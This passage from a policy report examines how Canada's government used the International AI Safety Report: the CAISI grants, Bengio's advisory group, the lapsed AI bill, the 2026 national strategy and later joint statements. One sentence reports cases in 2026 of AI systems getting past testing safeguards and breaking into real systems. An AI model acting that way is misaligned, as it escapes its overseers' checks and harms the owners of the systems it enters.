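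As of early December 2026, Britain does not appear to have announced a third edition or a chair for one. Bengio may be willing to continue, but he would have to combine the work with his UN post. If someone outside Montréal took over, Mila would have no obvious reason to keep five people in the Secretariat.

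## What the Canadian government did with the findings

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, cited Bengio's appointment as an example of Canadian leadership on AI governance. "We're already front and centre when it comes to thought leadership," he told Hemmadi from the Bletchley summit.

Britain made the appointment, so it reflects well on Canadian research but shows little about Canadian policy. What Ottawa did with the Report is a better test of Champagne's claim.

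The evidence that the Canadian government used the Report's findings varies widely in strength. It is strongest where an official or a government document cites the Report, and weaker where the government acted on a problem the Report describes without citing the Report. Such a match may be a coincidence, because the Report cannot recommend policies and many other sources describe the same problems. The weakest evidence is a link through Bengio alone. He was co-chairing Champagne's advisory council on AI before Britain commissioned him, so his influence in Ottawa does not depend on the Report.

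### The safety institute's research programme

The clearest citation dates from 29 January 2025, the day the first full edition came out. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that the research programme he co-directs would try to answer some of the Report's questions, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*. The programme is part of CAISI, the safety institute that the federal government had launched two months earlier to study the risks of advanced AI. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, runs the programme with $27 million of federal money. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.)

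CIFAR planned two kinds of grant. Up to six one-year projects would get as much as $100,000 each, for work on subjects such as identifying AI-generated content, training language models on synthetic data, and protecting privacy in health care. Networks of researchers would get up to $700,000 each over two or three years for harder problems, such as how developers, users and regulators could share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems so that developers could fix them.

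But Papernot is not a government official, and the programme was well under way before the January 2025 edition. The Logic reported that the government had set aside $50 million for a safety institute in its April 2024 budget, a month before the interim version appeared. CIFAR began taking applications for the first grants the day after the full edition came out. The Report therefore did not prompt the programme and probably had little effect on the first call for projects, although the organisers could have drawn on the interim version. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, a member of the Report's Secretariat, among the programme's advisers.

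Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing note for the AI minister, gives the fullest public account of what followed. In June 2025, CIFAR announced ten of the one-year projects, four more than planned. They cover misinformation, models that reflect human values, and safety in real-world use. Two networks followed in November, one on AI-generated content in the justice system and the other on AI models that handle some dialects worse than others. If CIFAR kept to the maximum grants it had announced, these 12 awards cost at most $2.4 million, or about 9% of the programme's money.

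This work matches the Report only loosely. Neither network works on sharing information about vulnerabilities, and Bengio dropped bias from the Report three months after the dialect project began. The work of the National Research Council, a federal agency, is closer. By late 2025 it had started 13 projects for CAISI, some on the risks of autonomous agents and on ways to evaluate models. CAISI had also signed a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, where the Report's Secretariat is based, to fund research on keeping AI systems acting as their makers intend.

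The note lists projects but no findings from them. It recounts the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits without mentioning the Report. The institute's web page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, does not mention the Report either. The institute published its first blog post there in July 2026, 20 months after its launch, advising evaluators on what to disclose about their tests of AI models. This is useful work on a problem the Report treats as serious. But neither the note nor the web page connects any project to a question from the Report, so outsiders cannot tell how far Papernot's programme has done what he said it would.

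### Bengio's advisory group

The Report seems most likely to influence Canadian policy through the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which the government set up in February 2025 to advise the innovation minister and CAISI on research, emerging risks and the institute's priorities. Bengio chairs the group, and David Duvenaud, one of its nine other members, helped write the 2026 edition of the Report.

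Almost nothing is known about the advisory group's advice. Its terms of reference call for a meeting every six to eight weeks, which would make at least a dozen by December 2026. They also call for the innovation department to write summaries that "could be published", but the government has put none on the group's web page. The department must approve any report the group writes before it is published. Bengio therefore has less control over what his advisory group publishes than he has over the Report.

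The group's web page cites the Report once, in Bengio's biography, as one of his credentials. The page does not use any of the Report's content.

Duvenaud did not yet know what the group would work on when the government named its members. *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he hoped the group would look at AI's long-term effects on society as well as immediate questions of regulation. He also said that nobody had a good plan for what to do if people disliked where AI was pushing society. The members had the Report and may well have pressed such concerns on ministers. Publishing the summaries would take the department little effort and would show whether they did. Members serve for two years, so the first terms end in early 2027.

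### The law that died

Bengio had also urged Parliament to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Champagne's main attempt to regulate AI. The act was part of Bill C-27 and would have placed legal duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. It died in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session and its unfinished bills. The first full edition of the report came out later that month.

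The bill died when the government prorogued Parliament for reasons unrelated to the Report. More importantly, no government has since proposed a general AI law to replace it. Ottawa has kept the voluntary code of conduct for generative AI that it launched in September 2023. In March 2025, Hemmadi reported that the innovation department had published guidance on applying the code and that six more organisations had signed it, including Intel and the bank CIBC.

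In November 2023, Bengio told The Logic that he supported a Canadian safety institute and a licensing regime for advanced models. Canada later created the institute, but the country has no licensing regime. It is hard to attribute the institute to his support, because Britain and the United States had just announced theirs at the summit, and Champagne was already considering one.

### Ministers and the national strategy

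Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, had an obvious opportunity to cite the Report on 5 February 2026, two days after the second full edition came out. At the House of Commons ethics committee, Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked him what he would do about artificial superintelligence. Solomon said that Hinton and Bengio were worried, that the Alberta researcher Richard Sutton saw it slightly differently, and that there was "not necessarily a lot of consensus". Thériault replied that experts disagreed about how much time was left, not about whether there was a risk.

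The Report, which Bengio and his colleagues had just published, would have helped both Solomon and Thériault because it covers where researchers agree and disagree about loss of control. Solomon did not mention it in that exchange. When Thériault asked whether he would recommend a pause in developing the most general AI, Solomon used Bengio's name as reassurance, answering that the government had invested $50 million in the safety institute, "working with Yoshua Bengio".

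*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in June 2026, follows the same pattern. It praises Bengio as a founder of modern AI and devotes half a feature to LawZero, his safety organisation, but never cites the Report that Champagne had been so quick to claim. It gives two examples of how Canada has led the world on AI governance: the Montreal Declaration, a statement of ethical principles, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

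Some of the strategy's promises match the Report's concerns. The government will spend $50 million to expand CAISI, as much as its original five-year budget, so that the institute can track emerging risks and evaluate models openly. This is about 2% of the strategy's reported $2.3 billion cost (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*). The department also sees value in monitoring and reporting AI incidents, but its list of actions includes no duty to report them.

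Most of the new laws the government promises address everyday harms involving privacy, online safety and deepfakes. Bengio dropped privacy from the 2026 edition. For threats from the most advanced models, which he kept, the government promises to work with the companies and with international partners. These priorities are reasonable for a country where deepfakes are already harming people and almost no one builds frontier models, but the Report had little influence on them.

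The government wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from the 12% that used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. It believes that people will not use technology they distrust, so it puts safety first as a way to increase adoption. "Trust is not a brake on innovation," the department writes. In his launch statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Mark Carney likewise promised to build trust so that Canadians could use AI "safely and with confidence". Solomon told MPs that his job was to be neither a cheerleader nor a doomsayer.

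Critics mostly objected that the strategy said little about how to carry this out. Ha (2026) made this complaint in the headline *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, and Stan found no concrete timetable for safety regulation. Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details" in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

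Taylor Owen of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, who had served on the government's task force for the strategy, had made a deeper criticism that February. He accepted that adoption depends on trust, but told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that Canadians' distrust was a reasonable judgement about systems that companies had deployed without meaningful oversight. He cited figures showing that 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI systems and 88% wanted stronger governance. He wanted Canada to revive and amend its online harms and consumer privacy bills, and did not think it needed a sweeping AI law. The strategy later promised legislation on both online harms and privacy.

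Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, is much closer to Bengio's concerns. In January 2026 he told the ethics committee that AI smarter than humans was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety. He wanted the cabinet to make it a priority and Canada to lead talks towards a global treaty. Some in industry have the opposite complaint. Nicole Janssen, who co-leads the Edmonton company AltaML and joined the main federal advisory council in 2025, said there was "still so much fear around the technology" and hoped Bengio's group would not add to it. These conflicting views give the government some reason to talk about trust instead of catastrophe, but it could still have cited a report that describes both.

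### The discussion at the British High Commission

In mid-June 2026, less than two weeks after the strategy came out, people from several AI policy organisations with government ties met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the Report. A reporter attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it, and described the meeting in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

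Bengio opened the event by video. He said that countries like Canada had a lot to gain from the AI race but also a lot to lose, especially if others used the technology "to dominate us economically". He added that Canada and its allies could keep playing a key role in making AI safer for the whole world. The Report's neutrality rule would have kept such an appeal out of the Report, but it did not cover his remarks at the event.

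Speakers then discussed whether "middle powers" could together form an authority over AI companies that was independent of the United States and China. The idea came from Carney's speech at Davos in January. One policy adviser complained that little had followed from the speech, and doubted that Canada could do much alone. The adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Canada did not have "the right chips" to make such a demand, and would need a coalition to get them.

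Events that month supported the adviser's view. A week earlier, the United States had halted the release of an Anthropic model, and Canada has no comparable means of doing so. At the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. A policy advocate at the Ottawa event was more hopeful, having heard staff at leading AI companies say they wanted middle powers to do more. But this was an anonymous account of private conversations, and those staff do not decide what their employers or the American government will accept.

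### The joint statements of autumn 2026

Canada used stronger language on 22 September, when Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries signed a statement at the United Nations saying that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" if not properly managed. The leaders asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

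The leaders' warning is close to the Report's subject, but the passages quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) do not mention the Report. The leaders based the warning on recent cases of AI systems getting past testing safeguards and breaking into real systems. The Report's 2026 edition came out before that summer's break-ins, while the UN Scientific Panel's brief came out the day before the warning. If Bengio's work influenced the wording at all, it was more likely through that panel.

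Solomon said the next day that Canada was advocating regulation alongside its partners. When reporters asked whether it was taking a leading role, he suggested that it was not. He described a much smaller role than Champagne's "front and centre", and his description is probably fairer.

On 9 November, Canada joined five other governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations in signing the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Such results would give the Report's writers better evidence. The signatories listed earlier efforts they were building on, including the Seoul summit's safety commitments, a G7 meeting and a session of the UN Security Council, but left out the Report. Bengio signed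 the declaration on behalf of LawZero.
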